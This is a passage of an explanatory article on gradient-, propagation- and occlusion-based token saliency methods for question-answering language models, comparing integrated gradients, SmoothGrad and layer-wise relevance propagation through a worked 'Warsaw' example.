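# Gradient, propagation and occlusion methods for scoring token importance, and their reliability for question answering

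## What does it mean for a token to matter to a model's answer?

A saliency method gives each part of a neural network's input a numerical score for its role in one prediction. In natural language processing (NLP), the parts are usually tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. The score may be called a relevance score, saliency or attribution. Software often displays the scores as a heat map, with higher-scoring tokens in darker colours.

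In question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and returns an answer. A developer who sees a wrong answer, or a right one that looks like luck, wants to know which words produced it. Token importance scores can help only if it is clear what they measure, and "how much this token mattered" has more than one meaning.

### From text to a score

A language model computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. *BERT* (2018) introduced a model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and the smaller version of that model uses 768 numbers per token. Each of BERT's input embeddings is the sum of three vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second of two texts.

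The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT. Each layer contains a mechanism called attention, which mixes information between positions, so after a few layers the vector at the position of "Warsaw" also carries information about the words around it. A network built this way is called a transformer.

The model ends by computing a raw score, called a logit, for each possible output. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The possible outputs depend on the kind of model.

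An extractive reader answers a question by selecting a span of the passage. BERT reads the question and passage as one sequence, and training for this task adds two learned vectors, a start vector S and an end vector E. If T_i is the final vector at position i, that position's start logit is the dot product S·T_i (the sum of the entry-by-entry products), and its end logit is E·T_i. A span from position i to position j scores S·T_i + E·T_j, and the answer is the highest-scoring span with j ≥ i. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the answer is "mask makers", so the model has to give "mask" a high start logit and "makers" a high end logit. To handle questions with no answer in the passage, BERT treats a special token at the front of the sequence as a "no answer" span and returns a real span only if it outscores that one by a set margin.

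A generative model instead writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token and appends it to the text. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the input and the answer tokens before it.

### Which output do the scores explain?

All saliency methods need a single number to explain, and a question answering model produces many. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) defines a word's relevance as its importance for or against the model's prediction of one particular class. The same word in the same text can therefore get a different score if a different class is chosen as the target.

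For an extractive reader, the output to explain can be the start logit, the end logit, or their sum. Different tokens can matter for each. For example, a preposition before the answer might help the model find where the span begins but do little to help it find where the span ends. One can also compute token importance for an answer the model did not give, such as the correct answer that it missed or a wrong answer that came close.

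A token's importance also depends on whether it is measured by its effect on the answer's logit or on the answer's probability. In an invented example, "Warsaw" has a logit of 3 and its only rival, "Paris", has a logit of 1, so softmax gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.88. Removing a token that supported only "Paris" lowers the logit of "Paris" to −1 and leaves that of "Warsaw" at 3, which raises the probability of "Warsaw" to 0.98. The token therefore had no effect on the logit of "Warsaw" but lowered its probability. As a compromise, one can explain the difference between two logits, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) did for pairs of verb forms in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. The scores then give a contrastive explanation of why the model ranked one form above the other.

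When a model writes out its answer, we must also choose how much of that answer to explain. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) takes as its target the probability of the whole response or of any span from it. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football game and asked how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. It answered 21 yards, then added a sentence listing all three distances, 27, 21 and 25. Someone who wants to know where "21" came from should not explain the full response, because its probability also depends on how the model came to add the list and how it worded its sentences. If the target is a later span, everything the model wrote before it counts as input, so part of the relevance can fall on the model's own earlier words instead of the passage. The same holds for models that write out intermediate reasoning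 before they answer. For these, Cohen-Wang and colleagues score parts of the reasoning as sources for the final response.

### Faithful scores and convincing scores

Once the target is fixed, a set of scores can be judged by two standards that are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. Either can occur without the other. For example, a question-answering model might learn to return the only place name in a passage whenever a question starts with "where". A faithful heat map would highlight only "where" and the place name. Most people would find that map odd and prefer one that marks a word such as "born", even though the faithful map is the one that reveals the model's fault.

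They object to human judges because people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They extend this objection to human-made labels, such as highlighted evidence sentences, because these record what a model should have used rather than what it did use. Even a measurable benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

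Jacovi and Goldberg also think it unproductive to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a counterexample will always turn up. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and they suggest that a method could fail on some question answering task and still be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Although this is only a suggestion, it is a good reason for caution about results from sentiment classifiers, which make up much of the older literature.

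### Sensitivity and contribution

Whether an importance score is faithful depends on what it is meant to measure. Following Ancona and colleagues, Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish sensitivity from marginal effect. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes a little. The marginal effect, which they call saliency in the strict sense, is how much an input word contributed to a particular prediction.

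The input a model is most sensitive to may not be the one that contributes most to its score. If the score is 5a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 2, a small change in a moves the score five times as much as the same change in b. But a contributes only 0.5 of the total score of 2.5, and b contributes the other 2. A developer needs the sensitivities to find which input could most easily change the answer, and the contributions to find where the answer came from.

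In this toy model the contributions are easy to read off because the score is a plain sum. Deep networks are not sums, so judging a token's contribution means comparing the output with the token to the output without it. "Without" may mean setting the token's embedding to zeros, putting a mask token in its place, or deleting the word from the text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues include this comparison in their definition, under which a set of tokens influences the model if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) hold that every method of this kind relies on such assumptions. In their view, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both rest on the same choices, because otherwise the difference in choices alone may explain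 it.

### Three families of methods

The usual way to sort the methods in NLP goes back to the 2019 comparison by Arras and colleagues, who tested several of them on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. Bastings and Filippova took it up as a scheme of three families:

- Gradient-based methods compute how fast the chosen output changes as each token's embedding changes, and derive a score from that rate.
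- Propagation-based methods, chiefly layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), start from the output score and pass it back through the network layer by layer, with a fixed sharing rule for each kind of layer.
- Occlusion-based methods remove or blank out a token and record how the output changes.

The three families do not cover every method for scoring tokens. Arras and colleagues also tested contextual decomposition, which is specific to one type of recurrent network and belongs to none of the three. They excluded methods that rely on sampling or optimisation, and Bastings and Filippova left out surrogate methods such as LIME because they need more computation. A surrogate is a simple model, often a weighted sum, fitted to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input, and its weights serve as the token scores. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language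 Transformers*, use the same three family names but note that the categories overlap and that some methods fall outside them.

Other authors classify these methods differently, and the placement of LRP varies most. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, give it its own class alongside gradients, perturbation (their word for occlusion and related methods) and DeepLIFT, a similar backward method that measures everything against a reference input. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) has only two classes, with LRP under gradient-based methods and surrogates under perturbation. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) has four: gradient, perturbation, surrogate, and decomposition, which includes LRP. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) lists perturbation, gradients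 and linear approximations (surrogates). Sarpong and Commey group LRP with gradients because both use a backward pass, and put integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, in a separate family of path methods.

LRP can reasonably be treated either way. It is computed by backpropagation, the standard procedure for obtaining gradients, with some of the rules replaced. But Arras and colleagues (2025) point out that LRP divides up the logit itself, whereas a gradient describes the logit's rate of change. They add that LRP requires simplifying assumptions about parts of the network that plain gradients do not need. It is also fair to treat surrogates as a kind of perturbation method, since their raw data are the model's outputs on altered inputs.

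Attention weights set how much each position draws on every other position when a transformer layer mixes information. Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to prefer them to methods designed to show a developer which input tokens mattered to a prediction. An attention weight describes one step in the middle of the computation, and the vectors it weighs may already contain information from other tokens, whereas saliency methods typically cover the whole route from the input embeddings to the output. Attention weights are convenient because the model computes them anyway, but Bastings and Filippova call this a weak defence, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Theirs is a position paper, and the debate it summarises mostly concerned small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. But Sun and colleagues report that one of the central studies, by Jain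 and Wallace, included question answering, and that attention weights there too did not agree strongly with gradient or leave-one-out scores (the change in output when one word is removed). More recently, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaging the weights over all attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own set of weights, can be quite inaccurate. In the field-goal example, one head of Phi-3.5-mini put its weight on the three distances, while two others put theirs on seemingly unrelated words. Attention weights do contain usable information, though. When the researchers used removal experiments to learn how far to rely on each head, the weighted combination performed on a par with methods that run many removals for every new example.

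### The Warsaw example

A small invented case makes it possible to compute scores by hand and compare the families on equal terms. The question is "Where was Marie Curie born?" The passage contains the word "born" and names Warsaw twice. Suppose that the model's score for the answer "Warsaw" is

f = 2qc + (r1 + r2 − r1·r2)

Here q stands for "born" in the question, c for "born" in the passage, and r1 and r2 for the two mentions of Warsaw. Each variable is 1 if its token is present and 0 if it has been removed. With all four present, f = 2 + (1 + 1 − 1) = 3.

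| Missing tokens | Score f |
|---|---|
| none | 3 |
| "born" in the question | 1 |
| "born" in the passage | 1 |
| both "born" | 1 |
| one "Warsaw" (either) | 3 |
| both "Warsaw" | 2 |
| all four | 0 |

The first term matches the question to the passage, adding 2 points to the score only if "born" appears in both. The bracket adds 1 point if either mention of Warsaw is present, and having both adds nothing more.

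The formula is a simplification. In an extractive reader, each mention of Warsaw would have its own start logit, and removing both mentions would leave no answer to extract. The score f is closer to the logit that a generative model gives "Warsaw" as the next token of its answer. The two patterns in the formula are still common, because questions have to match passages and passages repeat information.

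Both patterns violate what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of each other. They find that the use of heat maps as explanations relies on this assumption, which they do not necessarily endorse. In the Warsaw example, removing one "born" has an effect of 2 points if the other is present and zero if it is not. Removing one "Warsaw" has an effect of zero if the other mention is present and 1 point if it is not. A heat map has only one number per token, so it cannot show both cases.

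So there are several defensible ways to divide the 3 points. Sarpong and Commey use a product of two variables, the same form as the qc term, to show that methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Integrated gradients gives each variable half of the credit if both are 0 in the comparison input, but gives all of it to the second variable if the first is already 1. For the 2 points from the match, each "born" gets 1 point if the comparison input is empty, and the "born" in the passage gets both points if the comparison input already contains the "born" in the question.

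## How do gradient-based methods score tokens?

Let f be the output to explain, such as the logit of "Warsaw", and let x_i be the embedding of token i. The gradient for that token, g_i, contains, for each number in x_i, the rate at which f changes when that number increases slightly.

Software computes the rates in two passes through the network. The forward pass computes f from the embeddings, and the backward pass applies the chain rule from f back to the embeddings. One backward pass yields the gradients for all tokens, so a passage of 500 tokens needs no more passes than a passage of 50. Gradient-based methods differ in how they turn each token's gradient vector into a single score, and in whether they also use gradients at points other than the real input.

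### One number per token

The simplest score is the length of the vector, its L2 norm:

‖g_i‖ = √(g_i1² + g_i2² + …)

Computing the gradient norm takes one forward and one backward pass. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a norm measures the largest change in the output that a small, fixed-size shift in the token's embedding could cause. The gradient norm therefore measures sensitivity. It is never negative, so a heat map of norms cannot separate words that support an answer from words that count against it. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit that covers reading comprehension models, uses the norm for all three of its saliency methods.

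Gradient×input comes from a different question: how much would f fall if the token's embedding were all zeros? For a small change d in the embedding, a first-order Taylor approximation treats f as a straight line, so f changes by about g_i·d. Setting the embedding to zero means d = −x_i. This gives

f(x) − f(x with x_i = 0) ≈ g_i · x_i

and the right-hand side is the gradient×input score. It also costs one forward and one backward pass, and it has a sign: a positive score means that, by this estimate, the token raises the output. The weak point is the word "small". Going all the way to zero is a long step for an embedding, and f may bend on the way.

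Positive and negative terms can cancel in a dot product, which can reverse the ranking given by gradient norms. If two tokens both have the embedding (1, 1) and their gradients are (3, −3) and (1, 1), the gradient norms are 4.2 and 1.4, but the dot products are 0 and 2. Shifting the first token's embedding in the right direction could change the output a lot, but shrinking it towards zero has no first-order effect. A third option is to sum the gradient entries without the embedding, but this is the same as a dot product with a vector of ones, a direction with no special meaning in the model.

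### Averaging over noise

A gradient describes a single point, and it can look quite different at a point nearby. SmoothGrad, a method from image classification, adds random Gaussian noise ε_k to the embeddings n times and averages the gradients:

(1/n) Σ g_i(x + ε_k), summed over k = 1 to n

This takes n forward and n backward passes. The result is still a vector, so the scores are signed if one takes its dot product with the embedding and unsigned if one takes its norm.

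Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, found that whether the noise helped depended on the choice between the norm and the dot product. They gave language models texts that stop just before a verb, and counted how often the highest-scoring noun agreed in number with the verb form that the model predicted. For a 16-layer transformer on newspaper sentences, using plain gradients, the noun agreed in 60% of cases with the norm and 55% with the dot product. With SmoothGrad on 30 noisy copies, the rates were 59% and 84%. The test somewhat favours signed scores, because a noun that makes the other verb form more likely should get a negative score, and a norm is never negative. It also measures plausibility, since it assumes that the model relies on the grammatically relevant nouns.

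Their faithfulness check gave less consistent results. They swapped nouns in template sentences for others with the same grammatical number, which should leave the model's reasoning, and hence the scores, unchanged. On the number-agreement sentences where the model predicted the right verb form, SmoothGrad raised the average correlation between scores before and after the swap from 0.37 to 0.60 for the transformer. For an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, it lowered the correlation from 0.53 to 0.48.

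### Saturation

In the Warsaw example, f = 2qc + (r1 + r2 − r1·r2), and each token's embedding is a single number, 1. The gradients at the real input are easy to work out:

- "born" in the question: 2c = 2
- "born" in the passage: 2q = 2
- the first "Warsaw": 1 − r2 = 0
- the second "Warsaw": 1 − r1 = 0

Because every embedding is 1, gradient×input gives the same four scores, and so does the gradient norm. They add up to 4 although f is only 3, since each "born" gets the full 2 points for a match that needs both. The two mentions of Warsaw each score 0, although together they are worth 1 point. Their evidence is saturated, meaning that while one mention is present, f is flat with respect to the other. SmoothGrad's scores also converge to 2, 2, 0 and 0, because in this formula the noise cancels out over many copies.

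The Taylor estimate is exact here because f is linear in each variable separately. Removing one "Warsaw" does leave f at 3, so its score of zero is correct. A developer would still be wrong to conclude from a zero that the model did not use the word.

In a deep network, the gradient×input estimate can also fail. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x increases from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient×input gives x, the only input, a score of zero.

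### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in response, collects gradients on the way to the real input. One first picks a baseline b, an input meant to carry no information, such as all-zero embeddings. One then moves in a straight line from b to x in m steps, averages the gradients along the way, and takes the dot product with the difference between input and baseline:

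IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ g_i(b + (k/m)(x − b)), summed over k = 1 to m

As m grows, the average approaches an integral. The cost is m forward and m backward passes, and the scores have a sign.

In the Warsaw example with a zero baseline, all four variables rise together from 0 to 1. When they equal α, the gradient for each "born" is 2α, which averages 1 over the path, and the gradient for each "Warsaw" is 1 − α, which averages 0.5. Early on the path, neither mention of "Warsaw" is fully present, so each still adds something to f. IG therefore gives both mentions credit that the other gradient methods miss.

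| Method | Passes (forward + backward) | Sign | Each "born" | Each "Warsaw" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 + 1 | no | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient×input | 1 + 1 | yes | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, many noisy copies | n + n | with the dot product | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| IG, zero baseline, many steps | m + m | yes | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

The scores total 3 because IG satisfies an axiom called completeness, which means they add up to f(x) − f(b), here 3 − 0. Each score can therefore be read as a token's share of the change in output, and the total can be used to check the arithmetic. With only four steps, the sum formula gives 1.25 for each "born" and 0.375 for each "Warsaw", a total of 3.25, so four steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(b), but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Passing this check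 does not make the scores more faithful. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) went from 50 to 250 steps on a BERT sentiment classifier. The gap between the total and f(x) − f(b) shrank from 0.30 to 0.06, but the results of tests that mask the top-scoring words barely changed.

A second axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores, even if their architectures differ. Otherwise, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the scores may carry information about the architecture. Plain gradients satisfy this axiom too, because a function's gradient is the same however the function is computed.

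These axioms allow more than one set of scores. Suppose the path adds the tokens one at a time, first "born" in the question, then "born" in the passage, then the two mentions of Warsaw. The scores are then 0, 2, 1 and 0, which also add up to 3 and do not depend on the implementation. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry, because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Averaging over several paths can also be symmetric but give different scores. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, IG gives all the credit to the first input, while averaging over both orders of adding the inputs gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

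### Points between words

In a language model, a half-present "born" is an embedding halfway between "born" and the baseline, and matches no word in the vocabulary. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its gradients at these points may reveal little about how it processes real text.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to fix this by using a path that isn't straight. Their method starts at the real word and picks a suitable word from its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It adjusts that word's embedding just enough that every entry keeps moving towards the baseline, then repeats the search from there. They tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on three sets of film reviews each, and report better results than IG and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. For BERT on SST2, a set of short review sentences,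 masking the top-scoring 20% of words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.24 for IG.

Both methods had used the padding token's embedding as their baseline. When Enguehard switched to the mask token, IG's figure on the same model and dataset rose from 0.24 to 0.35, while the discretized path stayed at 0.29. Plain IG now did better in most comparisons. The padding baseline had apparently harmed IG's results more than the unnatural points on its path had.

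Enguehard's own remedy, sequential IG, moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. It did even better in most of the tests, but its running time grows with the number of words, and 2,000 IMDB film reviews took about five days for BERT. The scores also no longer add up to f(x) − f(b) for the whole text. Instead, the total for each word equals the change in output when the mask token replaces that word. This is a leave-one-out score, which can be computed exactly with one extra forward pass per word. In the Warsaw example, with zeros in place of the mask, sequential IG returns to scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the repeated evidence again gets no credit.

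The only comparison here on extractive question answering shows small differences. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) spaced the intermediate points evenly along the straight line and tested this method on a BERT reader with 950 question–answer pairs from SQuAD, a dataset of questions on Wikipedia passages. After they masked the top-scoring half of the tokens, the output for the start position fell by 0.742 with their method, 0.732 with plain IG and 0.724 with Sanyal and Ren's. Completeness holds for curved paths in theory, but in practice the median error in the total was about 19% for the evenly spaced path and 37% for Sanyal and Ren's.

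### What should "no information" look like?

Every choice of baseline for text has a drawback. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero vector because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, but they admit that it is not a valid input to a text model. Enguehard objects to padding because its embedding is untrained and could lie close to a real word by chance. The mask token, by contrast, is trained, since BERT learns by filling in masked words. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) add a fourth option, the average of all embeddings in the vocabulary. They also keep special tokens, such as the separator, unchanged in the baseline so that these receive no score.

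One way to test whether a baseline is neutral is to run the model on it alone. IG distributes only the difference f(x) − f(b), so if the baseline already produces a high output, the scores leave that part unexplained. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that at 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for a row of mask tokens and 1.12 for a row of padding. At one token, it was 1.36 for the mask token and 1.40 for padding, so even the mask token was far from neutral in very short inputs.

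GPT-style generative models have no mask token, so integrated gradients (IG) has to use zeros or padding as its baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that training doesn't teach these models to treat either one as an absence of information. It applies IG to a diffusion language model, which learns to predict masked tokens at every position and so has a trained embedding for missing information. This gives the IG path a better starting point, but the intermediate points are still blends of mask and word embeddings, which don't occur in training because it replaces whole tokens.

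Liu and colleagues return to gradient norms, which need no baseline. Instead of taking the gradient of one word's logit, one of their scores takes it along the direction in the model's final vector that would most change the whole distribution over next words. Another uses the gradient of the model's confidence. Each score needs one backward pass. On six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, these two scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The tasks were translation and predicting a word from its context. A drawback for question answering is that the scores explain the model's prediction as a whole, while a developer may want to know what supported one particular answer.

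Recent comparisons on large language models do not rank the older methods consistently. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses token scores to steer a model's behaviour, found IG more reliable for that purpose than plain gradients and SmoothGrad. *Noiser* (2025) compared methods on LongRA, a test set for long-range dependencies between words. On one of its two faithfulness measures, a graded version of the masking test, IG scored 3.66 and gradient×input 1.94 with Llama 3 8B, but with Llama 3.2 1B gradient×input scored higher, at 1.87 against 1.62. These figures may be unreliable, because the table lists identical results for two Gemma 2 models of different sizes on eight of its ten methods, which looks like a copying error.

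## How do propagation-based methods score tokens?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works back from the output to the token embeddings, dividing the score at each layer among the neurons of the layer below. A neuron here is any single number that the network computes. Bach and colleagues proposed LRP in 2015, originally for networks without recurrence, such as image classifiers. For most kinds of layer, researchers largely agree on a simple rule for dividing the score. They disagree about the steps where a network multiplies two numbers that both depend on the text, and attention contains several of these steps.

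### From the output back to the tokens

LRP first runs an ordinary forward pass and stores the value of every neuron. It then sets the chosen output's relevance to that output's value, such as 3 for a logit of 3, and the relevance of all other outputs to zero.

Much of a network's computation takes place in linear layers, where each neuron j adds up weighted inputs and a constant, the bias:

z_j = Σ a_i w_ij + b_j, summed over the inputs i

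The usual rule for these layers is the ε-rule. It passes relevance back in proportion to what each input added to the sum:

R_i = Σ [a_i w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))] · R_j, summed over the neurons j that input i feeds

Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1, with weights 3 and −2, and a bias of 1. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, so z = 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. If the neuron's relevance is also 5 and ε is negligible, the inputs receive 6 and −2, and 1 stays with the bias. An input that lowered the output gets a negative score, and another input can get more relevance than the neuron had.

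The small number ε prevents division by a value close to zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99 and there is no bias, then z = 0.01, and without ε the inputs would receive 300 and −299 times the neuron's relevance. With ε = 0.09 the shares are 30 and −29.9, but they add up to only a tenth of the relevance, and ε absorbs the rest. In practice ε is much smaller; for example, *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) used 0.001.

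An activation function such as ReLU takes in one number and returns one number, so the identity rule passes the relevance on unchanged. A token's score is the sum of the relevance of all the numbers in its embedding at the bottom of the network, and it can be positive or negative. The procedure requires one forward and one backward pass.

Conservation means that the total relevance is the same at every layer, so the token scores add up to the output score. Unlike integrated gradients, LRP aims to divide the whole output and needs no baseline input. The ε-rule conserves relevance only approximately, because biases and ε absorb some of it. One can leave a bias's share with the bias, as Arras, Montavon and colleagues did by default, or spread it evenly over the neuron's inputs. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) follows Bach and colleagues in treating the bias as an extra input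 with a value of 1. The bias's relevance then still counts toward the total, but none of it reaches a token.

Conservation alone doesn't guarantee good scores, since giving all 3 points to a comma would also satisfy it. Achtibat and colleagues therefore also require the division at each layer to approximate the behaviour of the function that the layer computes.

### When LRP is the same as gradient×input

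In some networks LRP gives exactly the scores of gradient×input. To see why, set ε to 0 and divide each neuron's relevance by its value. Call this ratio ρ. At the output, relevance and value are equal, so ρ = 1. In a linear layer, dividing both sides of the ε-rule by a_i gives

ρ_i = Σ w_ij ρ_j

This is the chain rule for a linear layer, so ρ is the gradient. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, and the identity rule leaves their relevance unchanged, so ρ stays the same. Where ReLU returns zero, the neuron contributes nothing to the next layer and receives no relevance, and its gradient is also zero. Max pooling keeps the largest of several numbers, and LRP matches the gradient here too if it assigns all the relevance to that number. At the embeddings, the relevance is the value times ρ, which is gradient×input.

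The equality therefore holds when ε = 0 and the only nonlinear steps are ReLU and max pooling. In such a network, LRP has the same saturation problem as gradient×input. In the earlier example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the constant 1 at the output receives all the relevance, so x scores zero.

Gradient×input and LRP differ for other activation functions. For f = tanh(x) at x = 3, the output is 0.995 and the curve is almost flat, so gradient×input gives x a score of 0.03, while LRP's identity rule gives it the full 0.995. In general, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the activation function's slope σ′(z), while LRP uses the ratio σ(z)/z instead. The difference affects most language models because they use smooth activation functions, such as GELU in Flan-T5 and SiLU in Llama 2.

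This ratio also makes LRP simpler to implement. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes LRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient. The software replaces the local derivatives at activation functions, attention and normalisation, then runs a standard backward pass. The scores depend on where those replacements occur, which violates implementation invariance.

### What should a product do with its relevance?

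In the product z = u·v, each factor acts as a weight for the other. Applying the ε-rule to both factors therefore gives each one the full relevance of z, which doubles the total. Gradient×input behaves the same way, which is why it gave each "born" 2 points for a match worth 2 in the Warsaw example. In their 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues say that one earlier study ran LRP on recurrent networks but used ordinary gradients at the products. They consider its results for those networks inconclusive because using gradients there breaks conservation.

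The problem first became pressing with the LSTM, in which gates control what the network remembers. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another number, the signal, and so sets how much of it gets through. Arras and colleagues describe four rules for such products. If the gate is 0.9 and the signal is −0.8, the rules divide the relevance R of their product as follows:

| Rule | Gate's share | Signal's share |
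|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | R |
| Proportional: value divided by the sum of both values | 9R | −8R |
| Absolute: the same with absolute values | 0.53R | 0.47R |
| Equal split | 0.5R | 0.5R |

All four rules conserve relevance. The proportional rule treats the product of gate and signal as a sum, so when the two nearly cancel in the denominator, it assigns them large shares of opposite sign, even though nothing cancels in the product.

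Arras, Montavon and colleagues introduced the signal-take-all rule in 2017. They give the gate no relevance because its value already affects the product in the forward pass. When the gate is near zero, the product is small, so it adds little to the next layer and little relevance comes back to the signal. But a word that influences the output only by opening or closing a gate receives no relevance for that influence.

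They tested the rule on an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. With "very negative" as the target, negations such as "not" got a negative score before words like "horrible" and a positive one before words like "good", so context words received relevance in this model. The ten words with the highest LRP scores for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "excellent", while the list from squared gradients included "broken-down" and "lackadaisical". These results are evidence that LRP scores are plausible, but the comparison favours LRP because squared gradients have no sign and so can't separate words that support a class from words that count against it. The classifier was also weak, with 46.3% accuracy on the five classes.

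Achtibat and colleagues justify equal splitting more formally by deriving it from Shapley values. This method from game theory introduces the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. With a baseline of zero, a product stays at zero until the last factor is introduced. Each of the N factors comes last equally often, so each gets 1/N of the relevance. A first-order Taylor approximation gives the same result if one omits the constant term or splits it evenly.

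In the Warsaw example, equal splitting works on the formula as written:

f = 2qc + r1 + r2 − r1·r2

The output relevance of 3 is the sum of four terms with the values 2, 1, 1 and −1. The ε-rule for sums gives each term its own value as relevance. The first term's relevance is split equally, so each "born" gets 1. Each mention of Warsaw gets 1 from its own term and −0.5 from the last term, for a total of 0.5.

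| Method | Passes (forward + backward) | Sign | Each "born" | Each "Warsaw" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, equal split | 1 + 1 | yes | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

These scores match those from integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and they take a single backward pass to compute. If the "born" in the question counted as a gate, the signal-take-all rule would give it a score of 0 and give the "born" in the passage a score of 2.

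### Two ways through attention

In a transformer, each attention head computes three vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by a constant, gives an attention logit. A softmax turns these logits into weights A, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

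Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a query. The text thus affects the output both directly and through the attention weights, a distinction made in *RelP* (2025), a study that applies LRP to components inside language models. The influence through the attention weights can be crucial for question answering, because the question may determine which part of the passage receives attention, while the values there supply the answer.

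In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found that existing methods can badly violate conservation in transformers, mainly because of attention heads and LayerNorm. LayerNorm divides each vector by the spread of its own entries, so doubling every entry leaves the result almost unchanged. The slope in the direction of the vector is therefore close to zero, and this is the slope that gradient×input measures. Citing this work, Achtibat and colleagues report that a linear approximation at the actual input leaves over 99% of the relevance in the constant term at typical settings.

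The remedy of Ali and colleagues, conservative propagation or CP-LRP, treats both the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass. The step from values to output is then linear, and the ε-rule with ε = 0 applies:

R(V_ip) = Σ A_ji V_ip R_jp / O_jp, summed over j

Here j is the attending position, i is the position it attends to, and p is an entry in the vector. Relevance is conserved without a softmax rule, but queries and keys receive none of it. In effect, CP-LRP is the signal-take-all rule with attention weights as gates. If an attention head matched the two "born" tokens through its queries and keys, CP-LRP would give them no relevance for the match and pass all the relevance to the values the head attended to.

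AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, splits each product equally and sends relevance through the softmax as well. Both factors of AV get half. The rule for an attention weight is

R(A_ji) = Σ A_ji V_ip R_jp / (2·O_jp + ε), summed over p

and the rule for a value is the same except that it sums over j. The half that goes to the weights then passes through the softmax to the attention logits, and from there to the queries and keys in equal parts. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), which compares LRP with leave-one-out scores, sets out the same order of steps.

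For the softmax, the method uses a first-order Taylor approximation at the actual attention logits x. If s_i are the resulting weights and R_i is the relevance of each weight, the logit x_i receives

x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ R_j), summed over all weights j

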